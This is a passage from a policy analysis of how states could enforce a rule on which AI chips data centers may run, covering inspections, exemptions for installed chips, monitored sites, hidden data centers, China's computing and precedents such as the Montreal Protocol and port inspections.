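The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. On a $200 million fine for unapproved chips, a reward at the same rate would be $20 million to $60 million, which few technicians earn in a lifetime. Because the reward grows with the fine, an employee may wait for the violation to grow before reporting it. A bonus for early reports would help.

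Rewards would do little to encourage reporting by employees who expect to lose their jobs or suffer worse, so the law would have to protect them from retaliation and let them report confidentially. Baker and colleagues favor narrow, non-public reporting, which would also protect trade secrets. They are more wary of interviews that use lie detection technology, because a government could misuse the technology against its own citizens.

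### How states could check each other

A participating state might be tempted to inspect leniently to attract data centers. Other participants would want evidence that it was enforcing the rule, and they could get some of it without entering the country. For example, if chipmakers in one country report shipping 50,000 accelerators to another, and the second country's register shows 46,000, the two governments could investigate the difference.

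A joint inspection team could also repeat some inspections. Suppose a state says all its data centers are compliant, but 5% have violations. A team that thoroughly re-inspected 59 randomly chosen sites would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. The states could also test the inspectors by arranging with an operator to place a few unapproved chips in a hall and checking whether the next routine visit found them, much as airports test their baggage screeners.

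These checks work between governments that broadly trust each other. If a government were helping an operator hide chips, its inspectors wouldn't report them, and whistleblowers couldn't safely report them to that government either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would address this by letting the United States and China each verify the other's compliance independently, with their own intelligence agencies. It also includes challenge inspections, in which one party demands access to a site it finds suspicious. Under such an agreement, employees could also report to a foreign government or an international body.

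Governments may be reluctant to request inspections of each other's data centers. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had the right to request challenge inspections of each other since 1997, and none is known to have used it. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. Random inspections of foreign sites require no accusation, so an agreement that gave each state a fixed number of them every year would probably lead to more inspections than one that relied on challenges.

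States would also need a way to respond if they found another state's enforcement lacking. BIS has threatened to lower the US export control status of countries that tolerate evasion of its November rule, and to blacklist the people and companies involved. Participating states could agree on a milder first step, such as refusing to recognize a state's inspections until it allowed a joint team to repeat them. That state's cloud companies would then have to admit foreign inspectors or lose their customers in the rest of the group.

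## What would happen to chips already installed?

When a rule on chip use took effect, nearly every data center would contain unapproved chips, because no AI chip on sale has every feature that a strict rule might require. Switching them all off would halt most of the world's AI services, so lawmakers would have to decide how long old chips could keep running and on what conditions.

### How many old chips are there?

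Chipmakers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the number of physical chips in late 2025 at roughly 20 million, about the same as the number of H100-equivalents, because weaker chips from Google and Amazon happened to offset Nvidia's newest ones. Koopmanschap and Barten describe their figure of 20.2 million as a number of chips, but it is probably in H100-equivalents. The counts of physical chips and H100-equivalents are now diverging. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs with the power of two million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI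 chips*. Inspectors have to count the physical chips, although a limit on computing power applies to their H100-equivalents.

The total has grown a lot since 2025. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents would have grown to about 50 million by the end of 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months, which is consistent with Li's estimate.

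These figures count chips that makers have delivered, whether or not they are running. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. An exemption for "installed" chips would therefore treat millions of chips in warehouses and on trucks differently from identical ones in racks.

### How quickly would they become a minority?

Suppose the stock doubles every *T* months and all the additions are approved chips. After *t* months the total is 2^(*t*/*T*) times its original size, so the old chips' share is 2^(−*t*/*T*). Epoch AI found in 2025 that the stock of computing power from Nvidia chips was doubling every ten months. With *T* = 10, old chips would make up a quarter of the total after 20 months. The result depends heavily on *T*:

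| Time since the rule began | Stock doubles every 7 months | Every 10 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 30% | 44% | 71% |
| 20 months | 14% | 25% | 56% |
| 36 months | 3% | 8% | 35% |
| 60 months | 0.3% | 2% | 18% |

Growth could easily slow. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep rising so fast. An international agreement might also slow growth, and the draft treaty on superintelligence includes caps on chip production. If growth slowed, the old chips would remain a large part of the total for much longer.

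Old chips' falling share of the total can also be misleading, because their number stays the same until they fail or their owners retire them. Epoch AI thinks an accelerator typically lasts three to six years, and most of the current stock is less than two years old. If 50 million H100-equivalents were exempt and one developer ended up with 1% of them, it would have 500,000. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had about that much computing power at the end of 2025.

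Old chips lose some of their importance before they wear out. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. But a chip that is too slow to train the best new model can still run one, or train a model that would have been the best a few years earlier.

### Four ways to treat an old chip

Lawmakers could exempt old chips, update their firmware, put monitoring equipment around them, or get rid of them:

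| Treatment | Who pays | What officials can verify | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption until retirement | The state, for registering and counting the chips | The chip is old enough and is still in its rack | What it computes, and where it goes between visits |
| Firmware update | The maker for the software, the operator for the downtime | Identity, firmware and rough location | Whether the owner has extracted the chip's key |
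| Monitoring equipment | The operator, unless the state subsidizes it | That the chip is present, and how much data goes in and out | Much of what the chips compute among themselves |
| Removal or purchase | The operator if the state orders removal, taxpayers if it buys the chips | The chips that owners hand over | The chips that owners keep |

Exempting installed chips is the cheapest option at first, but it gives operators a reason to keep old chips longer. The United States exempted existing power plants from some of its air pollution standards in the 1970s, and many owners kept the old plants running for decades. The problem is smaller for chips because computing hardware improves much faster than power plants. The computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.5 years, so a new chip offers about four times as much for the money as one bought five years earlier. Even so, an exemption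 should have a fixed end date. Otherwise, an operator could keep replacing a chip's failed parts and claim it was still the same chip.

Firmware updates are a much better option for chips that already contain a suitable key. The H100 was Nvidia's first AI chip to support confidential computing, so an update probably couldn't bring the older A100 up to the same standard. The loss would be small, since Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about a million A100s and A800s (the version for China) sold from 2022 to 2023, with the combined power of only 320,000 H100s. Much less is publicly known about the keys in Google's, Amazon's and Huawei's chips. A firmware update can't add a tamper-proof enclosure to protect the key.

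Chips without a usable key could be fitted with a flexHEG. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a version for existing chips in less than two years. They also favor a simpler method, which limits how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips. For instance, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to anything outside the group.

The method works because training across several groups of chips needs far more communication than answering questions does. In ordinary training, the groups exchange corrections to all of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, every few seconds. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes per correction, each exchange would be 200 gigabytes and take almost four and a half hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second. Sending users 100,000 short pieces of text a second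 would use about 3% of the same connection.

Developers have found ways to train with much less frequent exchanges, though, so regulators might have to keep lowering the limit. The 128 chips could also train a smaller model by themselves. If each one performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a realistic speed for an H100, they would reach the draft treaty's ceiling for a training run, 10^24 operations, in about seven and a half months.

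Buying every old chip would cost $500 billion for a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, even at $10,000 each. Factories that already can't meet demand would also have to make the replacements. A purchase program makes more sense for owners with a few dozen chips, whom inspectors would otherwise have to visit for years. Buying 1% of the stock at the same price would cost $5 billion.

### Gathering old chips into monitored sites

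Governments could also control old chips by regulating where they are kept. The inspections and cameras that Scher and Thiergart suggest for declared data centers would work for chips of any age.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would go further by prohibiting anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal everywhere. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities, and would begin by checking whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones.

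Small owners would mostly be left alone. Sixteen H100s, enough for many university labs, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit into two servers. At 400 trillion operations a second each, these chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. If 100 such owners worked together, they could in theory do it in 18 days, though slow connections between them would add time. Scher and Thiergart worry about this kind of cooperation and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

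Most of the installed computing power would be easy to bring under monitoring. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and already keep most of their share in large data centers that could become monitored sites without moving the chips. The remaining 29% belonged to many other owners, some of whom would have to move their chips to someone else's monitored site or sell them. Governments would also have to find the chips that owners didn't declare.

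Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting" once the chips are in one place. The operator records what its chips do, and inspectors verify enough of the record to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Suppose inspectors can account for 99% of the time on 10,000 H100s. The other 1% comes to 72,000 chip-hours a month, enough for about 10^23 operations. The operator could reach 10^24 in ten months, so 99% isn't enough at a site of that size unless inspectors check different chips each time.

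### Would monitored sites make the features unnecessary?

Koopmanschap and Barten think that a combination of inspectors, cameras, chip features, and measurements of power and network use would be technically sufficient. If inspectors still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off and let inspectors verify that they stayed off. As a last resort, someone could cut the power to the whole building. Neither fallback depends on features in the chip, which is a strong argument for accepting old chips at monitored sites.

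Relying on inspectors alone, however, would take many people. Keeping one on duty around the clock requires about five full-time staff, so 1,000 sites would need about 5,000. Visiting every site once a year to look for unapproved chips would take far fewer, perhaps several hundred. Round-the-clock inspection would also require governments to tolerate foreign officials stationed beside their most sensitive computers. The draft treaty favors eventually building tamper-resistant features into chips because these would allow more uses of AI with fewer inspections.

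Governance features also matter if an agreement collapses. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in 2002 and restarted its reactor within months. If a government expelled chip inspectors, all its old chips would keep working, while chips with offline licenses would eventually slow down or stop. Location checks alone couldn't slow or stop a chip.

A participating state could reasonably allow old chips without governance features to run at monitored sites while still requiring the features in new chips. Allowing the same for new chips would be harder to justify, because makers would then have little reason to add the features.

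### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

The United States has already tried paying companies to remove equipment it distrusts. In 2020 Congress created a program to help smaller telecom companies replace their Huawei and ZTE equipment, and that December it provided $1.9 billion. The companies asked for about $5.6 billion. The FCC, which ran the program, approved $4.98 billion. That was $3.08 billion more than Congress had provided, so the FCC could pay most of the companies only about 40% of their approved costs.

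Each company was supposed to finish within a year of its first payment, but many couldn't afford to. In May 2024 the FCC told Congress that about 40% of the companies said they could not finish without more money. Some warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks. In December 2024, four years after the original funding, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The FCC was still extending deadlines in 2025, and much of the distrusted equipment kept running in the meantime.

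Replacing chips should be easier in some ways than replacing telecom equipment, which required companies to send crews to remote towers and keep rural phone service working. Data center operators replace their servers every few years anyway. But replacing chips would cost much more, and a government that ordered removal before it had the money could end up in the same position. It would do better to buy the installed chips in batches it could pay for in full, starting with those inspectors found hardest to monitor.

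### Identifying older drones

A US rule on drones is a closer precedent because it requires a feature instead of banning a manufacturer. The rule, known as Remote ID, makes most drones broadcast their identity and position while they fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published it in January 2021 and gave manufacturers until September 2022 to build the feature into new drones. Operators had another year to comply.

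The owner of an older drone can attach a broadcast module, which typically costs between $100 and $300, or fly the drone only in FAA-approved areas. The manufacturer DJI added Remote ID to some recent models through a firmware update. Owners of old chips might similarly comply by updating firmware, adding equipment or keeping the chips in an approved place.

Add-on Remote ID modules for drones do less than built-in Remote ID. A drone with the built-in version broadcasts its controller's position and won't take off if the system fails a self-test. A module broadcasts the takeoff location instead, and it can't stop the drone from flying. A processor added to an old accelerator could likewise be unable to stop the chip from running, unless it controlled the chip's power or connections.

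The FAA delayed enforcing the operators' deadline by six months, until March 2024, because modules were scarce and it hadn't approved enough flying areas. Enforcement of a use rule could be delayed in the same way if retrofits were late or monitored sites were full. Good figures on how many drone owners comply are hard to find.

In June 2024 the Government Accountability Office also reported that the signals weren't much use to the police. The local forces it spoke to knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. The FAA was planning a system to let police look up a drone's owner quickly, but had no timetable for it. A chip regulator would need its register and servers working before it made operators pay for retrofits.

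### Stockpiling and resale

Any exemption for old chips needs a cut-off date, and buyers will try to get more chips before that date. In August 2023, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new US export limits. Two months later, the United States restricted the main chip they had ordered, the A800.

A late cut-off would greatly weaken the rule even if nobody stockpiled. Suppose a government announces a use rule when the stock is 50 million H100-equivalents and exempts every chip bought in the next 12 months. If the stock doubles every ten months, ordinary sales will add another 65 million, and the exemption will cover more than twice as many chips as existed at the announcement.

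Factories can't quickly make many more chips, so a rush would mostly change who buys them. The greater danger is that makers would postpone adding the features while customers paid extra for chips without them. An earlier deadline for makers, as in the drone rule, would help with factories in participating states. For all other chips, the safest cut-off is the day of the announcement. Congress set a retroactive cut-off for the telecom program, which pays only for equipment that companies obtained by 30 June 2020, almost six months before Congress provided the money.

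A chip's exemption should depend on when the factory made it, since a seller can backdate an invoice and an operator can claim that a boxed chip was already in use. Owners could have 90 days to register the serial numbers of their old chips, and any chip they left out would lose its exemption. This would give honest owners a strong reason to declare everything, including spares.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the exemption transfers to the buyer when a chip is sold. If it does, old chips could become more valuable than newer ones to anyone who wants to avoid oversight, and brokers would buy them from small owners. If the exemption ends with a sale, owners who no longer need their chips would look for buyers in non-participating states. The government could let owners sell exempt chips only to monitored sites. It could also offer to buy any chips those sites don't want, and pay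 close to what a foreign broker would.

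## Which gaps would remain?

Exempt chips that foreign brokers buy would end up in states outside the scheme, where a use rule is least effective. Within participating states, the rule would cover most of what a manufacturing mandate misses, as long as operators run their chips openly. The two large remaining gaps would be undeclared data centers and computing in states that never join.

### The manufacturing gaps, one at a time

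A factory outside the scheme could still make accelerators without governance features. The rule would stop operators in participating states from running these chips openly, but it wouldn't affect the chips the factory sells at home or to other states outside the scheme.

The rule closes the packaging gap in the same places, and slightly more reliably, because a missing enclosure is hard to hide from an inspector holding the board. But dies from a supervised fab could still go to an outside packaging plant and then to a data center in a non-participating state. Only the mandate can prevent that, by requiring the fab to account for where its dies go.

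The rule partly closes the gap left by altered chip designs. It bars a full-speed version without the features from data centers, but a version just below the performance threshold stays legal. The rule also narrows the gap left by chips made before the mandate, at a pace that depends on how long those chips are exempt.

For states that never join, the rule changes very little, except for computing that their companies sell to customers in participating states.

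A rule on which chips data centers may use has no effect, on its own, on a chip smuggled into a non-participating state. A mandate that Nvidia build governance features into every new chip would help more, because smuggled chips would still have those features, and an offline license could eventually slow or stop the chips. Participating states would therefore want both the rule and the mandate.

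### How much computing is in China?

China would be the most important non-participant, because it makes its own accelerators and has AI companies close to the frontier. In October 2026, IFP estimated that those companies get about 24% of their computing from Nvidia chips they rent in other countries and about 22% from smuggled chips, according to 정, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report. IFP expects their total computing to reach 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

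Those shares amount to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents rented abroad and 1 million smuggled. The remaining roughly 2.5 million would be Chinese chips and legal imports. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) also concludes that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing. He estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new US licenses, less than 1% of IFP's total.

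A use rule would cover the rented chips if the countries that host them, such as Malaysia, joined, whoever the customers were. The smuggled, imported and domestic chips are in China, so the rule would not apply to them unless China joined. Those chips come to about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, seven times the computing power that Amazon's Project Rainier campus had at the end of 2025. If the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, that is 7% of the total.

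An earlier estimate implies a smaller total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the computing power that smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of around two million. The uncertainty is large, but both totals are far more than a country would need to train a capable model.

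China's factories supply far fewer AI chips than its companies want. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. A B300 is slightly more than twice as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers, so Huawei's output would equal roughly 140,000 to 360,000 H100s. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, their combined computing power would still be only about 4% of Nvidia's output. It considers two million a very aggressive assumption. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), Epoch AI also puts Huawei below 4% and thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

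IFP's forecast for 2027 is harder to reconcile with these production figures. According to ServerNews, IFP expects China to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year, about 65% of them on US-designed chips. That leaves about three million on other chips, so either Chinese output would have to rise steeply or the current estimates are too low. Huawei has brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters, to early 2027. IFP also assumes that Chinese companies' rented computing will grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That now looks doubtful because IFP based it on trends from before the November rule on remote access.

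A small share of the world's computing can support advanced AI. IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing for AI training as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. It attributes this partly to distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A state with 7% of the world's computing could therefore stay outside the rule and remain fairly close to the frontier, particularly if it could keep distilling other countries' models.

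### Hidden data centers

Operators in participating states could also escape the rule by not declaring a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small an undeclared site would have to be for outsiders to miss it. For each detection method, they identified the outward sign it depends on, then used published studies and equipment makers' designs, rather than a search of their own, to judge when that sign disappears.

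| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large site that would be difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

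Cooling equipment can reveal a large site. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers is worth investigating. A 1,000-chip site doesn't need towers, and its chillers look like those used for millions of square meters of ordinary floor space.

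The main evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four sites is a small sample, and a better classifier or a patient analyst might find some that this one missed. Scher and Thiergart warn that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others of any size. Infrared images can at least show that a building stays at nearly the same temperature day and night, which suggests that computers are running in it constantly.

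Electricity records become weaker evidence at about the same size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to check individually. Above 0.1 megawatts there are 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of mid-size commercial customers have loads similar to those of the smallest ones. Cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and some factories also draw steady power around the clock, as data centers do.

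Investigators can use sales records to find chips in buildings that look ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in its 2025 count to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Some of those may be the chips that smugglers took to China. Even when investigators know who owns chips, they may not know where the chips are. Grunewald writes that Nvidia initially found only about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had reportedly imported, though Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them after visiting more warehouses.

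Baker and colleagues suggest looking at purchases of other specialized data center equipment as well as chips. They also recommend checking a building's design for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. To hide chips, an operator would then have to keep the purchases, the building and the staff out of every record, which gets much harder as the site grows.

#### When an operator tries to hide

An operator could hide the chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, or build underground. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already have ways to detect underground construction. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if operators actively conceal them. Their figure of a million unaccounted-for chips is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but a very high one.

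Operators might also hide chips in underwater data centers, which need no cooling towers because the water carries away the heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether thermal, acoustic and visual surveillance could find such sites, and describes their feasibility at the scale of frontier training as unclear. Microsoft's best-known test, off the Orkney islands from 2018 to 2020, used a container with about 240 kilowatts of computers. At 1.5 kilowatts per H100, an operator would need more than 60 of those containers for 10,000 chips, plus ships to sink them and cables to power them.

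Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis and that the effect of concealment is very uncertain. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten considered only technical limits, and courts, sovereignty and commercial secrecy could stop inspectors before technical limits do. They also didn't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

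Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. Controlling production would make the search easier, because if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, investigators would have to search only for chips that already existed when an agreement began. Under a use rule that left outside factories unsupervised, hidden sites could keep receiving new chips. A reporting limit of 16 H100s would also cover sites about 600 times smaller than those that satellites reliably find. To find sites between those sizes, the state would depend mostly on sales records and whistleblowers.

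### Military and other state sites

Governments know where their own data centers are but may not want anyone else to inspect them. El Capitan, a supercomputer at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has about 44,000 AMD accelerators, each roughly as fast as an H100. Together they provide less than 0.1% of the world's computing power, but almost 3,000 times the draft treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster.

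States often insist on national security exemptions. The US agreement on stricter nuclear inspections lets the government exclude sites and activities of direct importance to national security. A defense ministry would have further reason to seek an exemption from a rule on chip use, since it wouldn't want chips that could stop working if an outsider withheld a license. Location checks would also reveal where the military kept its computers.

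An unlimited exemption for military computers would be risky even if few exist now. A government could move a company's training run into a military building, or classify the company's whole data center. Participating states could require each other to cap the number of exempt accelerators and declare the total, but not the locations. Chipmakers' delivery records would provide a rough check on that total. Each government's own security-cleared inspectors could verify that exempt chips stayed in military use, though other governments would have little reason to trust them. The cap matters more than the inspections because a government determined to train a secret model could still do it at an exempt site.

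### Small clusters and slower chips

A developer could split a large training run among sites that are each too small to attract attention. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for its V3 model. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each could supply that in about 12 days if they lost no time to communication. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, fifty such sites would take about two months to reach 10^26 operations, 100 times the draft treaty's ceiling.

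Slow connections would add to these times, but researchers have reduced the delay. In 2023, Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips exchange updates about 500 times less often than in ordinary training. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100s across three continents. That model was small, and coordinating 50 secret sites would be far harder than coordinating volunteers, because each site would add staff, landlords and suppliers who might reveal it. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten list low-bandwidth training among the trends that make any computing threshold harder to maintain.

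If a use rule had no exemption for small clusters, running unapproved chips at any of these sites would be illegal. That would help prosecutors after someone found the sites, but it wouldn't help anyone find them. An exemption for university labs would make this gap worse, since a developer could then rent many exempt clusters without breaking the rule. Lawmakers could prevent this by counting all clusters working on the same model as one cluster.

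Chips below the performance threshold would also remain a gap in large, openly declared data centers. A million Nvidia H20s can do arithmetic about as fast as 150,000 H100s. Limiting the total speed of a site's chips would close most of this gap where inspectors can enter. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards, so it doesn't show how easily someone could hide a cluster of those.

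### How much would the rule cover?

The share of the world's computing under the rule is the product of three fractions: the share in participating states, the share of that which operators declare, and the share of declared chips that comply. If participating states hold 80%, operators declare 97% of it and 99% of declared chips comply, the result is:

0.80 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.77

For a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, this means:

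| Where the computing is | Share | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Declared and compliant | 76.8% | 38.4 million |
| In non-participating states | 20.0% | 10 million |
| In participating states, but undeclared | 2.4% | 1.2 million |
| Declared, but in breach | 0.8% | 0.4 million |

About 86% of the uncovered computing is outside the participating states. If those states halved both the share of their computing that is undeclared and the share in breach, coverage would rise by less than two percentage points. It would rise by almost ten points if states with half of the outside computing joined.

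These percentages are assumptions, but they have some basis. Koopmanschap and Barten think a million chips might remain unaccounted for, which is about 5% of the stock they considered, and some of those chips are in countries unlikely to join. The 80% participation rate depends on which states join. If China were the only holdout, participating states would have about 93% of the computing, and the rule would cover about 89%. Participation could not reach 80% without the United States, because five American companies own about 71% of the total and keep much of it there. At a participation rate of 35%, coverage would fall to about 34%.

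Old chips that run under an exemption also count as "compliant". If the total stock doubled every ten months, old chips might still make up 44% of it a year after the rule began. In that case, only about 43% of the world's computing would both be covered and have working governance features.

An operator with nothing to hide has little reason to leave a site undeclared, so the 1.2 million undeclared H100-equivalents would be more worrying than the same number chosen at random. They would be enough for 120 sites of 10,000 each.

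### What would bring outsiders in?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expects a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states. The coalition would offer them benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and sanction them if those weren't enough. This is plausible for a country like Malaysia, which buys foreign chips and sells computing to foreign customers. But this account doesn't explain what would persuade China or the United States to join.

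Two older international systems dealt with states that did not join. One restricted trade with those states, and the other applied its standards to their ships whenever they entered a member's port.

#### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its Article 4 restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Members banned imports of the main CFCs from these countries starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. They also banned imports of listed products containing the chemicals, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and some of its customers. But a non-member could still trade if it proved it met the treaty's limits, so the restrictions penalized countries more for exceeding those limits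 than for not joining.

By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, and countries have since phased out almost 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. UN scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions probably helped persuade countries to join. South Korea exported refrigerators and cars and had planned to expand its CFC production, but it joined in 1992, and analysts often credit the restrictions. Money also mattered. In 1990 richer members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' costs, and China and India joined within two years. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply, and chemical companies were already making substitutes. It is therefore hard to say how many countries the trade restrictions alone would have persuaded.

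Members also considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics that a factory had cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided that such a ban wasn't feasible, because nobody could tell from a finished product whether the chemicals had been used. Participating states could refuse unapproved chips, as treaty members refused CFCs, but they would struggle to refuse models trained on those chips. A model can cross a border as a file or as answers to users' questions, and nothing in it shows what hardware its developer used.

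Hidden data centers would be harder to detect than violations of the ozone treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. A hidden data center releases heat but no distinctive chemical that a monitoring station in another country could measure.

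#### Inspecting foreign ships

Several shipping treaties, including the main ones on safety and pollution, require members to give ships from non-member countries "no more favorable treatment" than ships from members. Port inspectors check a foreign ship's certificates and examine the ship more closely if they find a problem. A ship from a non-member may not have the right certificate, so inspectors have to examine the ship itself. They can detain a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it.

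This removes most of the advantage of registering a ship in a country that refuses to join. The main safety treaty now covers about 99% of the world's merchant tonnage, including ships registered in Panama and Liberia, whose loose rules used to attract owners. Inspectors in the European and North Atlantic group detained between 9% and 10% of the ships they inspected in 2000 and about 4% in recent years. Better enforcement explains only part of the drop, since owners also scrapped old ships and inspectors changed how they chose which ones to board.

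A use rule is much closer to this system than to the Montreal Protocol. It would apply the same test to every accelerator in a participating state, whether or not the chip maker's government had joined. That also makes it easier to defend under WTO rules. Chips from a non-participating state would arrive without a trusted factory certificate, so a laboratory would have to examine them more thoroughly, as inspectors do with uncertified ships.

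The comparison with shipping fails because a ship has to enter a port to deliver its cargo, while an accelerator in Shenzhen can serve a customer in Paris. Even in shipping, some owners avoid strict ports. Hundreds of aging tankers now carry sanctioned Russian and Iranian oil between countries willing to receive them, often with doubtful registration and insurance. Owners of chips in non-participating data centers could avoid the rules in a similar way, without having to move the chips.

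Participating states could put more pressure on outsiders by adding trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol. They could refuse to sell accelerators, high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking equipment to states that didn't apply the rule, with an exception for states that proved they met the same standard. China's memory shortage suggests this would hurt China. But the United States and its allies already restrict many of these sales to China, so they have less left to threaten. They might get further by offering to lift some restrictions if China joined.

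### Market access and separate supply chains

Supporters of a use rule can argue that chipmakers will add governance features to avoid losing customers in participating states. This is convincing for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon as long as the United States takes part, because most of their chips go to data centers there or in allied countries. A company that did not add the features would lose most of its business to competitors that did.

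The threat is much weaker for Huawei. Chinese developers already want more chips than Chinese factories can supply, so Huawei would lose little by staying out of foreign data centers. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to foreign computing, according to 정. Huawei's position could change around the end of the decade if Chinese production outgrows Chinese demand and Huawei needs export customers.

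Even then, Huawei might add the features only to chips for export. Makers sometimes sell one design everywhere because separate versions are expensive. Apple, for example, switched its new iPhones to USB-C worldwide in 2023, ahead of a European Union deadline. But a chipmaker could turn many governance features on or off in firmware at almost no cost, so it would have much less reason to keep them on in countries that didn't require them.

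The opposite argument is that such rules would drive China to build a separate supply chain faster. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a similar dispute about US export controls. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, and his allies argue that tighter controls would make China self-reliant sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing. Their opponents, including Anthropic, want to use the American lead while it lasts.

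Rhodium Group compared the computing installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies under two policies. In one, the US government makes deals that let Chinese companies rent American computing through large US cloud companies. In the other, it enforces strict controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. For 2030, Rhodium Group estimates that the United States would have this many times as much computing as China:

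| US policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If controls don't affect how fast Chinese production grows, the United States keeps a larger lead with strict controls, whether that growth is slow or quick. Huang argues that they do affect it. But even if strict controls caused the whole difference between slow and quick growth, the American lead would be fivefold, the same as with deals and slow growth. On these figures, controls would have to speed up Chinese production by an extreme amount to be self-defeating by 2030. The figures are projections, though, and a self-sufficient China could catch up later.

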